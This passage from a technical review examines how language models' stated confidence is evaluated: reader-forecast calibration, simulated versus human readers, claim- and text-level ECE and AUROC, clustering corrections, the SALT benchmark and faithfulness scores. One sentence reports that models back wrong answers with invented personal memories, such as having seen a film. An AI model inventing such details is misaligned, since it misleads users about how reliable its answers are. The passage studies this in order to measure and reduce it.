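In Band and colleagues' definition, a model writes a text $z$ in response to an open request. The reader later meets a related question $x$, whose true answer is $Y$, and uses the text to form a forecast $f(x,z)$, which gives each possible answer a probability. The model is *linguistically calibrated* for this reader if the forecasts are calibrated. The version that they measure considers only the reader's top answer $\hat y$, the one with the highest probability:

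$$\Pr\bigl(Y=\hat y \,\big|\, f(x,z)_{\hat y}=c\bigr)=c \quad\text{for every } c$$

This is the usual definition of calibration, applied to the reader's top answers. A stricter version applies the same test to every probability in the forecast. In both versions, the result depends on the reader. The same text can be calibrated for someone who takes "probably" to mean 75% and overconfident for someone who takes it to mean 90%.

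Calibration under this definition helps readers make decisions. Suppose a reader loses 1 point for a wrong answer and 0.3 for "I don't know". A reader with confidence $p$ in an answer expects to lose $1-p$ points by giving it, so should answer only if $p$ is above 0.7. Band and colleagues use a 2021 theorem by Zhao and colleagues to show that, with calibrated forecasts, no other threshold gives a lower average loss. The reader can also calculate the expected loss in advance. Without calibration, both guarantees can fail. If a text states every answer with certainty and 63% of the answers are right, the reader always answers and expects to lose nothing, but loses an average of 0.37 points per question, compared with 0.3 for never answering.

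These guarantees hold even if the text is uninformative. A reader who gives every top answer a probability of 0.63 is also calibrated, but never answers and loses 0.3 points each time. Never answering is the best policy when the forecast has no information about which answers are right, but a text that separated right answers from wrong ones could reduce the loss further.

Band and colleagues also used this approach to train Llama 2. The model first wrote eight paragraphs for each request, and Claude 2 summarized them in one, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. They then trained Llama 2 to write such summaries directly. Finally, they rewarded each new paragraph based on the logarithm of the probability that a simulated reader gave to the correct answer. This is log loss with the sign reversed, so the expected reward is highest when the reader's forecast matches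 the true chances.

### From a quiz question to a score

The evaluation starts with a quiz question and its answer, for example from the trivia dataset TriviaQA. Claude 2 turns the question into an open request for a paragraph on the subject, and the tested model writes the paragraph. A simulated reader, also Claude 2, lists every answer to the quiz question that it finds in the paragraph and gives each one a probability. The evaluator compares the top answer with the reference answer and computes ECE over all the questions.

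Band and colleagues had Claude 2 decide whether two answers to a question mean the same thing, because comparing them letter by letter would reject many correct answers. For example, one paragraph uses "dormancy periods" for the times when plants stop growing, while the reference answer is "Dormant". For scientific questions they used a stronger model, Claude 3 Opus, which had to recognize "HER2-negative" as short for "human epidermal growth factor receptor 2-negative".

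Matching by meaning works well for short answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o compare trivia answers, typically two words long, with reference answers. It agreed with human scoring on 97% of 336 questions. In Band and colleagues' test, people and Claude agreed less often about whether the top answer was right. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.74 for the calibrated model. With about 60% of answers right, that implies they agreed on roughly 88% of questions. Some of the disagreement may come from choosing the top answer, since the answers were inside whole paragraphs.

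That choice can be hard even when the paragraph gives exact numbers. One question is what Hiram Percy Maxim, the inventor of the car muffler, invented for guns. The calibrated model's paragraph gives a 50% chance to the Maxim gun, 25% to the silencer and 25% to the machine gun. But the Maxim gun is a machine gun, so a reader could give the top answer 50% or combine two answers for 75%. The right answer is the silencer, but ECE ignores its 25% because only the top answer counts.

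### How large was the improvement?

The table compares the calibrated model with a baseline that Band and colleagues trained from the same Llama 2 model by rewarding correct answers. Jeopardy has general-knowledge questions, SciQ has science exam questions, and BioASQ has biomedical questions written by experts. The calibrated model was trained only on TriviaQA.

| Test | Baseline accuracy | Baseline ECE | Calibrated model's accuracy | Calibrated model's ECE |
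|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, simulated reader | 63.3% | 0.367 | 64.7% | 0.108 |
| TriviaQA, human readers | 59.6% | 0.404 | 60.1% | 0.116 |
| Jeopardy, simulated reader | 64.1% | 0.359 | 65.7% | 0.088 |
| SciQ, simulated reader | 56.1% | 0.439 | 56.9% | 0.213 |
| BioASQ, simulated reader | 38.0% | 0.620 | 38.9% | 0.342 |
| Biographies, claim by claim | 39.9% | 0.601 | 46.8% | 0.266 |

The baseline's confidence was fixed at 1, so its ECE equals its error rate, and much of the improvement could come from hedging of any kind.

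Band and colleagues recognize this problem and use reliability diagrams to show that the calibrated model did more than state its average accuracy. On TriviaQA, its confidence covered a wide range, and answers with higher confidence were right more often. Their results tables list accuracy and ECE but not AUROC or the Brier score, so it is hard to tell how well the texts separated right answers from wrong ones.

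The model adapted poorly to harder subjects. Average confidence can exceed accuracy by at most the expected calibration error (ECE). If the calibrated model erred only toward overconfidence, its average confidence was about 0.76 on TriviaQA and 0.73 on BioASQ, a drop of about 3 percentage points, while its accuracy fell by 26.

GPT-4 is a stronger baseline. On a sample of 1,000 TriviaQA questions, its ordinary paragraphs had an ECE of 0.220, again with confidence set to 1. Asking it to include probabilities lowered this only to 0.212. Showing it eight example paragraphs with confidence statements lowered it to 0.119, close to the calibrated Llama model's 0.108. GPT-4 was also right more often (80% against 65%).

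The biography test uses a claim list instead of readers' forecasts. Band and colleagues had the models write biographies of 500 people, then used Claude 2 to split the texts into claims, remove the subjective ones and check the rest against Wikipedia. The result is evidence that training on quiz questions improved the confidence statements throughout a text, but any errors in splitting or checking the claims could affect it.

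The calibrated model's claims were also true 7 percentage points more often, although its training had not covered biographies. Band and colleagues attribute a similar gain in an earlier version of the model to less precise claims, which are easier to get right. Models with similar ECEs can differ greatly in usefulness. GPT-4's ordinary biographies had an ECE of 0.282, slightly worse than the calibrated model's 0.266, but 72% of GPT-4's claims were true, compared with 47% of the calibrated model's.

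### Do simulated readers agree with people?

A simulated reader is much cheaper than a person, and the two ECE values for the calibrated model on TriviaQA, 0.108 and 0.116, are almost the same. But people and Claude often disagreed about individual paragraphs. For the calibrated model, the correlation between their readings of confidence was 0.626, compared with 0.886 between human annotators. These disagreements may not show up in ECE because it averages over many texts. If Claude reads one paragraph as 20 points more confident than people do and another as 20 points less, the differences can cancel.

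The figure for human agreement is less certain, because Band and colleagues computed it on only 5% of the samples, or about 50 paragraphs. The true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.81 to 0.93, which is still well above 0.626. For the model without its final stage of training, the correlations were 0.719 between people and 0.618 between people and Claude, a difference that chance could explain.

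The selection of annotators probably made Claude's readings look closer to people's than they are. Band and colleagues tested 117 workers on examples with unambiguous answers, kept the best 15, and later removed five whose agreement with Claude had fallen below a kappa of 0.40. Excluding careless workers is reasonable, but the kappa cutoff also excludes careful people who read hedges differently from Claude.

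The human readers received the reference answer with each paragraph, then reported how much confidence the paragraph gave its top answer and whether that answer was right, so they were not really making forecasts either. Someone who knows an answer is wrong may read the same hedge as weaker. The test therefore supports the simulated reader's interpretation of the text more than it supports a prediction of what people would believe after reading it.

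Many of the calibrated model's confidence statements were percentages, which are easy to interpret. Ordinary hedges are harder, and in Tao and colleagues' experiment even GPT-5 often interpreted them differently from people. Yeh and colleagues use several language models as readers, which makes the result less dependent on one model's interpretations but cannot correct a mistake that all the models make.

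Another risk is that if the same reader helps to train a model and then evaluates it, the model could learn phrases that this reader interprets differently from other readers. Band and colleagues used Claude's forecasts to train the simulated reader that supplied the rewards, and chose the final version of the model by its ECE with Claude as the reader. The low ECE with human readers suggests that this was not a serious problem, though those readers had passed a filter based on Claude.

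### Can readers ignore what they already know?

If a reader already knows that Brandt was born in Bruges, a paragraph that names Ghent won't change the forecast much. The forecast then measures the reader's knowledge instead of the text. Band and colleagues told people and the simulated reader to ignore their background knowledge, because they wanted to study users who rely heavily on the model.

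Language models have difficulty ignoring what they already know. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) used a model as a listener that accepted or rejected trivia answers. Telling it to ignore its own knowledge did not work well, especially when the same model had written the answers. The researchers therefore replaced the answer with a marker wherever it appeared in the text, so that the listener had to rely on the wording around it. This works for questions with a single short answer, but it would be harder to apply to a biography, where other details may reveal what is missing.

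What a model knows about a topic can affect how it reads a probability word. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, for example, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) showed ChatGPT two passages with the same structure, in which scientists call a conclusion "probable". ChatGPT used "conclude" in its headline for the passage about human causes of climate change, but "suggests" and "possible" for the one linking vaccines to autism. The weaker headline is better for the public, but a simulated reader with this bias could mistake a false claim made confidently for a cautious one.

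An evaluator working with human readers can leave out the questions those readers can already answer. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues did this in a test with 100 trivia questions, which left 79 answers from the original model and 78 from a model trained with the simulated listener. People accepted 32 of the original model's 42 wrong answers, but only 17 of the trained model's 41. They accepted almost the same number of right answers from both, 31 and 30. This is good evidence that the trained model's wording helped people detect errors, although only five annotators took part.

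Another option is to measure what readers know before they see the text. *KnowledgeGain* (2026) evaluates science news with simulated readers who answer questions from background knowledge, read the article, form a short memory of it, and answer again without looking back. The method matches the mix of reader types found in a human study and adjusts the simulation so that right, wrong and "I don't know" answers are distributed like those of people. The score is the gain in accuracy, so it does not measure calibration. But an evaluator could ask the same simulated readers for probabilities, which would show how a text affects people who already have beliefs about its subject.

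### What if the text gives no answer?

A paragraph about a subject may not answer the evaluator's specific question. Band and colleagues count such a paragraph as a wrong answer with a confidence of 1, the harshest possible penalty. This stops a model from improving its score by avoiding difficult questions, but it treats omitting the answer or saying "I don't know" like a confident error.

Suppose a model writes 100 paragraphs. In 80 of them it gives an answer with 75% confidence, and 60 of these answers are right. In the other 20 it abstains. Under Band and colleagues' rule, ECE is 0.20, although none of the paragraphs is misleading. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues leave abstentions out of ECE, which gives 0. They report the share of abstentions separately, which matters because their method raised it from under 1% to 25% for one model. Without that number, a model that answers only easy questions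 could look better than one that attempts them all.

A real reader who learns nothing from a text would spread the forecast over several answers. If someone considers ten cities equally likely as Brandt's birthplace, the top answer gets a probability of 0.1 and should be right about 10% of the time, so it would add little to ECE. But forecasting this way requires sensible beliefs about the subject, and the reader is instructed to ignore background knowledge.

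### What do forecasts gain over claim lists?

The main advantage of readers' forecasts is that the evaluator chooses the question before seeing the text. A writer can lower the ECE of a claim list by adding easy claims, but those claims have no effect on a forecast about something else. For example, one of the calibrated model's paragraphs ends with the statement that there is certainly a term for elements with properties of both metals and nonmetals. This would count as a true and confident claim in a list, but it doesn't help a reader who has to name the term.

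The question also determines how much of a sentence to test. A reader asked to name the city where Brandt worked can see that Leiden and Delft share the 70%, whereas carelessly splitting the sentence into claims would assign 70% to each. A reader of the whole text can also take account of a general warning at the end, or of sentences that contradict each other. And because quiz questions come with answers, the evaluator only has to compare the reader's answer with the one supplied, without searching for evidence.

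Human readers also react to features of a text that no list of claims contains. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that models support wrong answers with invented personal memories, such as having seen a film in the theater. To measure the effect of length, Steyvers and colleagues had participants read a model's answer with an explanation and estimate the probability that the answer was right. Long explanations made people more confident than short ones but did not help them tell right answers from wrong. AUROC, which measures how well they could do this, was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers with only a short statement of confidence. It was 0.59 to 0.60 with the models' ordinary explanations, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence.

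A simulated reader that only extracts the stated probabilities would miss the effect of length. Band and colleagues' human readers might have missed it too, because they were told to interpret the paragraphs literally. Evaluators who want to know what a text leads people to believe should leave out that instruction.

### What do the questions miss?

Forecasts test only the parts of a text that bear on the questions. The baseline's paragraph about *Treasure Island* gets full marks for naming the right book, even though it wrongly says that Long John Silver arrives at the hero's inn. In the novel, that pirate is Billy Bones. Band and colleagues' quiz tests used only one question per paragraph and included it in the request for the paragraph, so most of what the model wrote had no effect on the score.

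The next table shows how much the choice of question could matter for the passage about Brandt, which gives her birthplace as Ghent and her birth year as 1921. According to the records, she was born that year in Bruges, studied chemistry and worked in Delft.

| Question | Reader's top answer | Probability | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In which year was she born? | 1921 | 0.95 | Yes |
| In which city was she born? | Ghent | 0.95 | No |
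| What did she study? | Chemistry | 0.75 | Yes |
| In which city did she work? | Leiden or Delft, tied | 0.35 | Depends on how the reader breaks the tie |
| Whom did she marry? | None | 1, by Band and colleagues' rule | No |

An evaluator who asks only about the year misses the serious error about the birthplace. The guarantee about decisions is also limited to the kinds of questions in the test. Band and colleagues accept that quiz questions are only a substitute for the questions people face in practice, and suggest collecting more representative ones.

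Huang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Decision-Oriented Text Evaluation*, judged market reports by how much money people and language models made from trades based on them, rather than by quiz questions. With short summaries alone, neither group consistently did better than random trading. Readers care about profits, but profits depend heavily on luck and don't show whether a report's confidence was justified.

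*SelfReflect* (2025) tests whether a summary conveys the range of answers that a model would give. A second model predicts a missing word in another answer from the first model, once after reading the summary and once after reading a set of sampled answers. The score is the distance between the two predictions. If the first model names Ghent in six out of ten answers and Bruges in the other four, a good summary should lead the second model to give Ghent a probability of about 60% and Bruges about 40%. The test needs no answer key, but it measures agreement with the first model's internal confidence, not with the truth.

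Asking many questions about each text would improve coverage, but the source of the questions would still matter. Questions based on a reliable biography of Brandt would reveal important facts that the text gets wrong or leaves out, but not an invented prize, because nobody would think to ask about it. Questions based on the text would include the prize, but someone would have to check whether she won it, just as with a claim list. Forecasts are therefore the better test when the evaluator knows what readers will use a text for, but finding unexpected false statements still requires a list of claims.

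## Should scores be computed per claim, sentence or whole answer?

The best unit depends on what people will do with the text. A historian who takes one fact from a biography needs to know how reliable the stated confidence in that fact is. A program that either publishes the biography or sends it to an editor needs one score for the whole text. These scores can differ because overconfidence in some claims can cancel out underconfidence in others when errors are averaged over the text.

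### How can an answer look calibrated when its claims are not?

To score a whole answer, an evaluator usually averages the probabilities of its claims and compares the result with the share that are true. Suppose a biography has five claims at 0.9, of which three are true, and five at 0.5, of which four are true. The average probability is 0.7 and seven of the ten claims are true, so the biography looks perfectly calibrated. But the ECE computed per claim is 0.30, and a reader who relies on the 0.9 claims is relying on the less accurate ones.

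The reverse can only happen with several texts, because within a single text the gap for the whole is never larger than the ECE of its claims. Here is an example with two biographies:

| | Claims at 0.9 (true) | Claims at 0.5 (true) | Average probability | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biography A | 8 (8) | 2 (2) | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Biography B | 2 (1) | 8 (3) | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Both together | 10 (9) | 10 (5) | 0.70 | 0.70 |

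Across the two biographies combined, 90% of the claims assigned a probability of 0.9 are true, as are half of those assigned 0.5, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0. But within each biography, the average assigned probability differs from the share of true claims by 18 points. It is too high in one and too low in the other.

Whole answers usually appear better calibrated than the claims in them. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* reports ECE at both levels for three small models, three sets of questions and five ways of estimating internal confidence. ECE was higher for the claims in 41 of the 45 cases, and in the other four the difference was less than 0.01. The gap could be large. When Mistral-7B judged the claims in its own biographies with some context, ECE was 0.248 for the claims and 0.083 for whole biographies.

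Brier scores for single claims are not comparable with those for whole texts, because the share of true claims in a text varies much less than the truth of a single claim. For calibrated claims at 0.7, the expected Brier score is 0.21 at the claim level but would be about 0.01 at the text level with 20 independent claims per text.

An editor may instead want to know the chance that a text has no errors. The average is a poor guide to this. If a text makes 20 claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is 36% if the claims are independent and 95% if they are all true or all false together.

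### Grading the whole answer

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models*, pointed out that "70% confident" is ambiguous for a long answer. It could mean a 70% chance that everything is right, or certainty that 70% of it is right. They therefore graded each answer from 0 to 5 and had the model assign a probability to each grade. For example, a model might give its answer a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5. The true grade can also be a distribution, since graders may disagree.

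They proposed three metrics. *ECE-M* computes ECE separately for each grade $s$, comparing the probability that the model gave to that grade with how often answers received it. It then weights each grade by its frequency:

$$\text{ECE-M}=\sum_s \Pr(\text{grade}=s)\;\text{ECE}(s)$$

*Correlation* compares the average grade the model predicted for each answer with the average grade the answer received. *Selective F1* tests whether the model can identify its good answers. The program keeps an answer if the model assigns a high enough probability to a sufficiently high grade. The F1 score combines the share of kept answers that are good with the share of good answers that the program kept.

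Huang and colleagues tested five models, including Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, on three sets of questions and one set of news summaries. They obtained the confidence distributions either by having the model grade its own answer repeatedly or by comparing the answer with others the model wrote to the same prompt. On ASQA, a set of factual questions, comparing answers worked better, with an ECE-M of 0.183 against 0.290 for self-grading. On the news summaries, self-grading was far better (0.152 against 0.645), perhaps because agreement between summaries is harder to judge. GPT-3.5 wrote the best answers to the ASQA questions but had the worst ECE-M of the five models. It still had the best selective F1, which is higher when a model has many good answers to choose from.

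ECE-M can also give a useless forecast a good score. One baseline put almost all its confidence on the lowest grade and got 0.282 on ASQA, slightly better than self-grading, although its correlation was close to 0 and its selective F1 was 0. Its score is close to the 0.28 that a forecast would get by always naming the lowest grade if answers were spread evenly over six grades.

These models are now old, and GPT-4 assigned most of the grades, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest. A distribution over grades is still useful for qualities such as clarity, which can't be measured by counting true and false claims. But the historian can't tell from a grade which date to check, even if the grade is perfectly calibrated.

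### Should long texts count for more?

An evaluator who scores claims from many texts has to decide how to combine the results. The usual method is *pooling*, which counts every claim equally, whichever text it comes from. Suppose a model states every claim at 0.9. Its biography of a famous chemist has 100 claims, 90 of them true, and its biography of Ada Brandt has 10 claims, 4 of them true. Pooling gives 94 true claims out of 110, or about 85%, so the model looks overconfident by about 5 points. If both texts count equally, the average share of true claims is 65%, and the model looks overconfident by 25 points.

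Pooling all claims measures calibration for a claim drawn at random from everything the model wrote. Weighting answers equally measures it for a claim from a randomly chosen answer, which is closer to the experience of someone who asks one question. To do this, the evaluator can weight each claim by 1 divided by the number of claims in its answer, then compute a single ECE. Averaging a separate ECE for each answer is worse, because chance inflates ECE in small samples.

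Claims also differ in importance. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) describes a method in which GPT-4o labels each claim as vital, okay or less important for answering the question, regardless of whether it is true. Such labels could help with the earlier sentence about Brandt's papers, which contained one false claim about the bequest and ten true background claims. When every claim was assigned a probability of 0.95, ECE was 0.04. If the bequest claim counts ten times as much as each background claim, ECE is 0.45. The factor of ten is arbitrary, so an evaluator should fix the weights before seeing the verdicts.

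### Can a model find the error inside one text?

Pooling affects AUROC more seriously, because the pooled score also compares true claims from one text with false claims from another. Suppose a model writes two biographies of ten claims each. It assigns a probability of 0.9 to every claim about a famous person, and nine are true. It assigns 0.5 to every claim about an obscure person, and four are true. The pooled AUROC is 0.77, but every claim within a biography has the same probability, so the probabilities don't help a reader find the errors in either one.

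*Within-text AUROC* compares only claims from the same text:

$$\frac{\sum_t\bigl(\text{pairs in text } t \text{ with the true claim higher}+\tfrac12\,\text{tied pairs}\bigr)}{\sum_t \text{all true–false pairs in text } t}$$

In the example, it is 0.5. Texts whose claims are all true or all false have no pairs, so they don't count toward the result. Long texts dominate this formula even more than they dominate pooled ECE. If half of the claims are true, a text with 100 claims has 2,500 pairs and a text with ten has 25. An evaluator can avoid this by computing AUROC for each text and averaging the results, but texts with only one or two false claims then add a lot of noise.

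Papers use the names of these measures inconsistently. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) calls pooled AUROC "macro" and within-text AUROC "micro", following *CLUE* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024). Elsewhere in machine learning, "micro" usually means pooling all the items. *Atomic Calibration* uses "macro" for the calibration of whole answers.

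*LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) applies the same distinction to several answers to one question. On TruthfulQA, whose questions cover common misconceptions, the AUROC of an error detector called HARP fell noticeably more than its competitors' when only answers to the same question were compared. More of HARP's pooled score had come from distinguishing hard questions from easy ones. On another question set, the pooled and within-question AUROCs were much closer for all three detectors. A detector that gives every answer to a question the same score always has a within-question AUROC of exactly 0.5, however good its pooled AUROC is.

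How the evaluator combines the data can change which method ranks first. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), the Gated Hybrid method had the highest AUROC on long answers, 0.731, when the researchers averaged over separate parts of the data. When they pooled the data, its AUROC fell to 0.688, behind another method at 0.728. This test had only 30 questions, so neither ranking is reliable.

Pooled AUROC is the right measure for deciding which texts need an editor, but within-text AUROC is the relevant one for deciding which sentence in a text the editor should check. A paper that reports only pooled AUROC doesn't show how well its scores identify the sentences to check within a text.

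### Why can 10,000 claims be worth only 2,080?

Claims from the same text tend to be right or wrong together. They share a subject, which may be easy or obscure, and a model that confuses two people will get many facts wrong at once. The standard correction for such dependence, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies to tests of AI systems, is the *design effect*:

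$$\text{design effect}=1+(m-1)\rho,\qquad n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{\text{design effect}}$$

Here $n$ is the total number of claims, $m$ is the number per text, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the truth values of two claims from the same text. The effective sample size, $n_{\text{eff}}$, is the number of independent claims that would carry the same information. With 500 texts of 20 claims and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 4.8, so the 10,000 claims carry as much information as about 2,080 independent ones. If 70% of the claims are true, the 95% margin of error on that percentage is 2.0 points, compared with 0.9 if all the claims were independent.

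Adding claims to each text barely increases the effective sample size. With 40 claims in each of the 500 texts, it rises only to about 2,270 independent claims. Doubling the number of texts instead raises it to about 4,170. At this correlation, no text counts for more than five independent claims, however long it is.

The formula works for averages such as accuracy or the Brier score. The *cluster bootstrap*, which resamples whole texts, is more general and can also be used for ECE and AUROC. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) uses it to measure how many planted errors automatic reviewers find in scientific papers. For a calibration test with 500 texts, the evaluator draws 500 texts at random with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. The evaluator then computes the score on all the claims in the drawn texts and repeats the process several thousand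 times. The middle 95% of the scores form the confidence interval. For ECE, the interval tends to be too high because resampling adds random variation that raises the measured error.

The effect of grouping on the interval varies between studies. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for groups of related questions made standard errors up to three times as large. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a comparison of research proposals written by language models, resampling whole groups widened the intervals by 11% to 27% and left the ranking unchanged. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows with simulated data that the usual formula for grouped questions gives unreliable intervals when there are few groups, and recommends a Bayesian model of the groups instead. A thousand claims from ten long biographies are therefore a poor basis for a calibration score,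 because they form only ten groups.

### SALT: long answers with exact solutions

All of these scores depend on correct verdicts. Amit and colleagues avoid the verifier altogether with SALT, a benchmark of tasks that each have exactly one correct long answer. A program generates the tasks and knows the solutions in advance. The main results cover six tasks, with about 1,750 problems and 55,000 units to check:

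- multiplying two matrices
- computing a Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of another
- predicting the output of a Python function
- deducing the truth values of variables from logical formulas
- replacing each letter of a DNA string with its partner (A with T, C with G)
- listing all the words of one kind, such as colors, in the order in which they appear in a passage

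Amit and colleagues call the smallest unit an atom, such as one entry of a matrix. A line is a larger unit, such as one row of the matrix. A unit is correct only if it exactly matches the solution at the same position. More than half of all atoms are DNA letters, so the researchers score each task separately and then average the scores across tasks.

The evaluation covered over 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. The tasks are tedious rather than deep, but on average the models got only 37.8% of the DNA letters right.

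Exact labels matter, according to an appendix, because random label errors pull AUROC toward 0.5, as Ielanskyi and colleagues' formula also predicts. The errors therefore shrink the differences between good methods most. If half of the units are correct and 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect score of 1 drops to 0.90, while a score of 0.6 drops only to 0.58. If the errors fall on the most damaging units instead of random ones, the score shifts by at most twice the share of wrong labels, or 0.20 in this example.

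Under exact matching, however, if a model leaves out one color near the start of a list, every later color is in the wrong position and counts as an error. When Amit and colleagues realigned the answers to allow for such shifts, measured accuracy rose, especially on the logic task. They kept strict positions for the main results because a correct number in the wrong row of a matrix is still a mistake.

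### Are larger units easier to rank?

In SALT, confidence separated right from wrong lines better than it did atoms. Pooled AUROC was consistently higher for lines across models, and the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance. ECE, however, was slightly better for atoms. Within a single answer, many models had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7 for atoms, so their token probabilities were little help in finding the wrong ones.

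Part of the advantage of lines may come from their length. The best confidence measure for ranking was the sum of a unit's token log probabilities, which falls with every added token. A longer line also has more places for an error. Length alone could therefore produce a good pooled AUROC for lines, much as it did for the short answers that Santilli and colleagues studied.

Results from prose point the other way. Bouchard and colleagues scored claims and sentences by counting support for them in repeatedly generated texts, and found that sentences were harder to rank. For biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best AUROC was 0.80 for claims and 0.68 for sentences. A sentence often combines a well-known fact with a doubtful one, and a single score has to cover both. In these biographies, 46% of the sentences counted as correct, compared with 72% of the claims.

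A better method can also rank small units in prose more accurately. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) tested scores for names and other entities in long answers by two Llama models. Measures based on token probabilities had AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.75, while *probes*, small classifiers trained on the model's internal activations, reached 0.87 to 0.93. The weak results for atoms in SALT are therefore better explained by the use of raw token probabilities than by the small size of the units.

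### Do errors build up through a text?

Models in SALT were more accurate early in an answer than later. When 15% of the preceding atoms were wrong, the next one was right only about half of the time. Errors could cluster this way simply because some problems are harder than others.

To test whether mistakes cause further mistakes, Amit and colleagues edited the models' partial answers on the DNA task and had the models continue. The correct next letter depends only on the input, so an edit doesn't change the solution. Replacing correct letters with wrong ones lowered the chance of a correct next letter by 23 points on average, while repairing wrong letters raised it by 12. The share of errors in the whole preceding answer mattered about twice as much as the share in the last ten letters. Even with the share of earlier errors held fixed, accuracy fell by about 43 points over the length of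 the answer, with nearly all of the drop in the first 67 letters.

Confidence did not fall as fast as accuracy. The ECE of the average token probability rose from about 0.2 near the start of an answer to over 0.5 near the end. A single ECE for the whole answer does not show this change.

Prose may behave differently from DNA strings, because it can have an introduction and a writer can leave out what they are unsure about, such as a later period in a biography. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) found no systematic rise in false claims toward the end of texts on varied subjects, and error detectors did not get worse for later claims. In *Atomic Calibration*, confidence fell from the beginning of a text to the end when models judged their own claims. When confidence was measured by support in other versions of the text, it was lowest in the middle,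 probably because introductions and conclusions contain general statements that recur in every version.

### Why did reasoning models rank their errors less well?

Amit and colleagues compared ordinary models with versions of the same size and design trained to reason before answering. The reasoning versions were 78% more accurate in relative terms and had better ECE, but their AUROC was 23% lower. An appendix gives a median drop in AUROC of only about 5% for reasoning models, or 12% when the prompt also asked them to think step by step, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

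The better calibration came from the better accuracy. Once the researchers controlled for accuracy, reasoning had no clear effect of its own on ECE.

The drop in AUROC does not necessarily mean that these models' errors have become harder to detect from their confidence. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 units wrong. Its confidence is low for 30 of the wrong units, but for the other ten it is no different from its confidence in the correct units. AUROC is then 0.875. If reasoning corrects the 30 low-confidence errors, only the other ten remain, and AUROC falls to 0.5. The new answer is better for the reader because it has 30 fewer errors, and the remaining ten are no harder to find than before.

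The way the SALT benchmark measures confidence may contribute too. It uses the token probabilities of the final answer and ignores the reasoning before it, where any uncertainty about the calculation would appear. A model that has already worked out a matrix entry only has to copy it, so it may give the number a probability near 1 even if the calculation was wrong.

### What do matrices and DNA strings reveal about prose?

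SALT's ranking of models by accuracy correlates with their rankings on MMLU-Pro (0.84) and GPQA Diamond (0.85), two established sets of difficult exam questions. Its results about confidence transfer less well. Amit and colleagues checked whether the confidence measures that did best on SALT also did best elsewhere. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the correlation for lines was 0.68 for AUROC and 0.74 for ECE. On MMLU-Pro, the agreement was weak. If the best measure changes between matrices and exam questions, there is little reason to expect it to stay the same for biographies.

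SALT errors also have different causes from factual errors. The prompt contains everything needed to solve a SALT problem, so a wrong answer comes from a slip in calculation or attention, whereas a wrong birthplace usually comes from missing or false knowledge. However, token probabilities should do better on SALT because a matrix entry has only one correct form, while a fact's probability is split among many phrasings. This makes their poor performance on atoms more worrying.

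SALT's answers contain no hedges, so readers see no stated confidence. Amit and colleagues asked models for numerical confidence, which performed worse than token probabilities, but they also adjusted many scores to fit the data before computing ECE. The adjustment that gave the lowest ECE replaced each score with the accuracy observed for similar scores in separate data, and it made AUROC worse. As with VOCAL's fitted values, an ECE computed from adjusted scores does not test how well calibrated the wording is.

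SALT is most useful for testing the evaluation itself. Because its labels are exact, a researcher can add a known share of wrong verdicts, merge small units into larger ones or switch from pooled to within-text AUROC, and measure how much each change affects the result. With biographies, an unreliable verifier would make these effects harder to measure.

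## What can be tested without knowing which claims are true?

Unlike SALT's tasks, most prose has no answer key. An evaluator can still test its *faithfulness*, the agreement between the confidence stated in the text and the model's internal confidence. This requires access to the model but not knowing which claims are true, so it works even for a prediction about 2030 or a claim that no search can settle.

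### How is faithfulness measured?

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, defined the usual measure. For a response with claims $A_1$ to $A_n$:

$$F = 1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl\lvert \text{dec}(A_i)-\text{conf}(A_i)\bigr\rvert$$

*Decisiveness*, $\text{dec}$, means stated confidence. A judge model, Google's Gemini Ultra, extracted the claim and scored its decisiveness. The same judge checked 20 further answers against the claim, and the internal confidence, $\text{conf}$, was the share that did not contradict it.

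Suppose a model states without hedging that Ada Brandt was born in Ghent. In 20 further answers, it gives Ghent 12 times and Bruges 8 times, so its confidence is 0.6. If the unhedged statement has a decisiveness of 0.95, its faithfulness is 0.65. If the model had written "probably", with a decisiveness of 0.75, faithfulness would be 0.85. An answer of "Belgium" would not count against Ghent, because a vaguer answer doesn't contradict a more specific one. The measure penalizes unnecessary hedges as much as missing ones.

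Averaging $F$ over many responses makes models hard to compare. If a model never hedges, its average faithfulness equals its average internal confidence, so it gets a high score if its answers rarely vary. Yona and colleagues therefore sort the responses into ten bins by internal confidence, average the faithfulness within each bin, and average the ten results with equal weight. This conditional score is called cMFG. A model that never hedges gets about 0.5, however often its internal confidence is high.

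### From 2024 to *MetaFaith*

The 2024 results are now of historical interest. Yona and colleagues tested five Gemini and GPT models on questions from Google users and on PopQA, a question set often about obscure people and works. When asked plainly, the models did not hedge at all and scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Asking them to express doubt raised their scores a little. The best scores were 0.70 for Gemini Ultra and 0.63 for GPT-4, both on PopQA. Gemini Ultra's score dropped to 0.53 when the prompt included examples of good hedging.

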